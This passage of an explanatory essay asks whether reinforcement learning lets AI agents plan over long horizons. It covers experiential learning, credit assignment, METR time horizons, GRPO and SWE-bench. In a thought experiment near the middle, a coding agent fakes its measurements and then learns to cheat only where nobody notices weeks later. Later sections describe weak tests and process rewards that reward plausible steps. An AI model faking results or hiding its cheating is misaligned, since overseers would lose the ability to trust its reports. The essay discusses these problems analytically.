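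The research will begin on an offline copy of EVE Online, without live players. That is sensible for safety, but live players are much of what makes planning in the game hard. EVE Online also has no final result like a game of Go. Players set their own aims, so DeepMind will have to choose what to reward.

### Learning from experience instead of simulators

The most direct defence of premise 3 comes from David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, who developed TD learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they concede that game-playing agents "did not leap the gap" to reality. Games are closed problems with one precise reward, they write, while reality is open-ended and has many rewards that seem ill-defined. The field then turned to learning from human text, which gave AI breadth, but in their view a system that imitates people can't go far beyond what people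 know.

They think that premise 3 is now becoming true because agents can use computers, run code and operate instruments. Their proposal has four main parts:

- The agent learns in one continuous stream that may last for years, so what it learned last month still informs what it does today.
- Its reward comes from measured consequences. A health agent might use resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor might use exam results.
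- A neural network combines these measurements into a reward that fits the user's goal, and the user's satisfaction corrects the combination over time.
- The agent learns a world model, for instance of how a user's heart rate would change after it recommended a gym, and plans with it.

Their best evidence so far is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. It started from about 100,000 proofs by people and generated 100 million more through RL. AlphaProof succeeded outside games, but formal mathematics resembles a game in the ways that matter here. A computer checks every proof, so the reward is exact, and a failed attempt has almost no consequences.

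A health agent would be much worse off. Suppose it designs three-month fitness programmes for a million users. It would collect four million results a year, about the number of games AlphaGo Zero needed to reach professional level. But AlphaGo Zero kept playing with better versions of itself as it learned, whereas the health agent would have to wait three months to find out whether a change had helped, so it could complete only four rounds of improvement a year. The results would also be noisier, since a user's heart rate depends on much besides the programme.

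Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a drug trial can't finish overnight, and they count this delay as a possible safety benefit because it may slow an AI's improvement of itself. They also say that new methods are needed to estimate value over long, unfinished streams of experience and to reason over longer periods. So they treat credit assignment over months as an unsolved problem, and the game wins are their reason for optimism about solving it.

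Silver left DeepMind and is now testing the idea with a company, Ineffable Intelligence. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). Three of the six cofounders who joined Silver had worked on AlphaStar. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describe the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." This plan is the purest form of premise 2, and AlphaStar is the strongest evidence against that premise.

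The investors also write that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". If that means a simulator, the company will keep the condition that all the game programs shared and will still have to cross the gap that Silver and Sutton described. Sutton and Khurram Javed, cofounders of a company called Oak Lab, take a different view. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations will always be a little wrong and it has to keep correcting them while it works. If they are right, no amount of practice before release would be enough, and premise 3 depends on agents that learn on the job.

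### A month between action and outcome

In the interview *Blake Richards on Why He is Skeptical of Existential Risk*, the neuroscientist Blake Richards said that current AI systems can't connect an action with an outcome that comes a month later. The interviewer later added that Richards was describing his lab's research, not arguing that powerful AI is hard to build.

A commenter objected that researchers at Uber had solved the problem in 2018 by beating Montezuma's Revenge. But that game is mainly an exploration problem, as Richards had said, so beating it does not show that a program can learn from a late reward.

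The difficulty of planning over a month depends on how many decisions the agent makes. An agent that decides something every minute, around the clock, makes 43,200 decisions in 30 days. At γ = 0.9999, the highest value Agent57 used, a reward at the end of the month would be worth about 1% of its full value at the start. An agent that makes one decision a day faces only 30 steps, and even at γ = 0.99 the reward keeps 74% of its value. Making fewer decisions reduces the discounting, but the agent still gets only one result a month, and unrelated events during the month add noise to it.

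One participant in the discussion agreed with Richards that RL from scratch mostly can't assign credit over long periods, but did not think that powerful AI needs it. The participant listed several ways around the problem:

- People or other AI systems can judge which of the intermediate steps were useful.
- Developers can supervise how a system reasons instead of what results it gets.
- A model that learns to predict enough difficult material may have to develop general intelligence along the way, including the ability to plan.

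The argument for the last of these is that people don't learn long-term planning by trial and error either, since they can't repeat a career many times for practice. On this view, premises 2 and 3 matter little, whether or not they are true, because a system could reach the conclusion without them. The participant was speculating at the time, but the first two suggestions have since become standard ways of training language models.

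### Does planning further ahead pay?

Some computer scientists accept that AI may one day plan over years but still reject premise 4. They compare long-range strategy to weather forecasting. A sophisticated model is much more accurate than a simple one a few days ahead, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer, until neither does better than predicting the seasonal average. If companies and countries are equally chaotic, a brilliant strategist would have little advantage over a competent one when planning ten years ahead. The sceptics also think that people competing with such a strategist would have AI help of their own. They doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would do much better than one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

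Another of their arguments against premise 3 is that if each step of a long task risks a dead end, the chance of ever reaching a reward to learn from shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. They think AlphaZero avoided this problem because the rules limit its moves and it can return to an earlier position and try another move.

Critics of the argument from chaos said that the weather returns to an average because the atmosphere stays within limits, whereas wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries. A small early advantage in something that grows can become larger with time. Others questioned what the sceptics had inferred from the fact that chief executives do not come from the very top of the range on intelligence tests. Firms also select chief executives for other qualities, which lowers their average score even if intelligence helps at every level.

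Results from games support the sceptics in one respect, since OpenAI Five gained less and less from longer horizons. But that was one game with frequent rewards, and no experiment in this literature measures how much a company would gain from planning a month further ahead.

The same sceptics think developers will have little need to give AI systems long-term goals, because short tasks that a person can check will bring most of the benefit. They also doubt that training on short tasks produces long-term goals by accident. After a few bad guesses at the start, a language model that repeated one word forever could predict its next word very easily. They argue that models don't do this because training scores each word separately and never rewards a sacrifice for the sake of later words. A low discount factor has the same effect.

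One critic used a thought experiment to show how developers could lengthen a system's horizon without meaning to. Suppose a company rewards a coding agent for good results in the first hour, and the agent learns to fake the measurements. The company finds out weeks later and adds the incident to the training data as an example of what not to do. The agent may learn to stop cheating, or it may learn to cheat only in ways that no one will notice weeks later. In the second case, training has taught it to take into account effects weeks away.

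### Agents that start from language models

By 2026, the systems handling the longest tasks outside games were agents built on language models. The model runs in a loop, and software called a harness carries out its commands, stores its notes and restarts it after errors. The best of these agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a fixed success rate, such as 50%. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks for AI agents, reports that the time horizon has grown roughly exponentially across recent generations of models. Chen, Wang and Qu hesitate to call this a law because it is unclear what counts as the same task for models of different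 eras, or whether the trend holds for messier work.

Time horizon differs from the horizon in RL, which counts decisions. A Gemini agent made fewer decisions in a 27-hour Minecraft run than AlphaStar made in a ten-minute game, because each program the agent wrote covered thousands of game steps. But a language model produces its output one small piece of text, or token, at a time, and if each token counts as a step, an agent's task can take millions of steps.

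A 50% success rate is also a lenient standard. If an agent completes half of its eight-hour tasks and fails at a constant rate over time, its chance of success on a task of T hours is 0.5^(T/8), which reaches 95% only when tasks last about 35 minutes. Chen and colleagues call this constant-rate model a useful starting point, but say that real agents depart from it. In Vending-Bench, where an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, the capable models made a profit in most runs. Yet every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. These meltdowns were not clearly linked to the model running out of context, and nobody can yet predict them reliably.

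### How their training assigns credit

Developers train these agents partly by RL, and they face Jang's problem of identifying the one good move among thousands. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern throughout their survey. The longer the task, the less the learner can infer about any one step from a single reward at the end.

A widely used algorithm called GRPO starts with the crudest answer. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a score relative to the group:

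advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose eight attempts produce two successes, scored 1 each, and six failures, scored 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then makes everything in the successful attempts more likely and everything in the failed ones less likely, just as AlphaGo's first RL stage did with won and lost games. For a step that occurs in all eight attempts, the increases and decreases cancel, while a step found mainly in the successes becomes more likely. This may partly explain why researchers found that GRPO implicitly gives credit to individual steps, although it receives only final results.

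Newer methods divide the credit more finely, either by assigning it to segments of an attempt or by comparing related attempts to see which steps they share. Another approach is to train a second model, called a process reward model, to score each step as it happens. In an experiment on mathematics problems, supervising each step worked significantly better than supervising only the final answer, but it took 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. Much of the later work tries to get these scores without human labour, for instance by using search to check which steps lead to correct answers.

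Process rewards are a form of shaped reward, and they carry the same risk that OpenAI encountered in Dota 2. A process reward model trained on unreliable examples tends to reward steps that look plausible instead of steps that are correct. Chen and colleagues add that the signals researchers use to train agents and those they use to evaluate them may rest on the same assumptions about what progress looks like. A mistake in those assumptions would then raise the scores and go unnoticed.

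### How much of this is reinforcement learning?

What the model learned from human text, what RL added, and the harness could each help explain why language-model agents handle long tasks. Chen and colleagues say that the same model completes noticeably longer tasks in a better harness, and they consider how much the model and the harness each contribute to be one of the most important open questions in the field. Separating the effect of RL from that of pretraining is at least as hard, because developers apply RL to a model that has already learned a great deal. DeepMind published AlphaStar's ratings with and without each ingredient. A comparable breakdown for a leading language-model agent, across tasks of different lengths, would be more useful for answering the question than another record-setting result.

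Language-model agents also resemble AlphaStar in how they were trained. Both began by imitating people and then improved through RL on outcomes. AlphaStar learned build orders from human games instead of having to discover them by chance, much as a language model learns how to write a program from its training text. If any game result anticipates the agents of 2026, it is AlphaStar's. AlphaZero learned without human examples, so it is a poor guide to how those agents came about.

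Their best results also come from work that is like a game in the ways premise 3 requires. A program passes its tests or fails them, and a coding agent can start again from a clean copy of the files as often as its developers can afford. Software is therefore good evidence for a narrow version of premise 3, limited to tasks that a computer can check and reset. Even in software, the tests can be unreliable. An audit of SWE-bench, a popular test in which agents fix real software bugs, found that about a third of the successful repairs had the solution in the bug report or its comments, and nearly another third passed only because the tests were too weak. Removing both groups cut one leading system's success rate from 12.5% to 4.0%. Those systems were much weaker than today's, but weak tests would distort a stronger agent's training just as badly.

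Part of the remaining disagreement is over the definition of RL. Silver and Sutton count any learning by trial and error, including a model that adapts to feedback within its context while its weights stay the same. By that definition, the Gemini agents in Minecraft were doing RL when they wrote down what had gone wrong and changed what they did next, but they were not by the narrower definition, in which rewards train the policy. The broad definition makes it easier to say that RL can handle long tasks, but it also makes the game wins less relevant, since AlphaGo, AlphaStar and DeepNash learned by changing their weights over millions of games.

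If Silver and Sutton are right, an agent should do its hundredth task better because of the first ninety-nine. Most benchmarks can't detect this because they score each task separately. Some new ones can, such as a version of SWE-bench that presents each project's bugs in the order they arose, so an agent can benefit from earlier repairs. Chen and colleagues found fewer than a dozen papers with such tests, although many developers say their agents improve from one session to the next.
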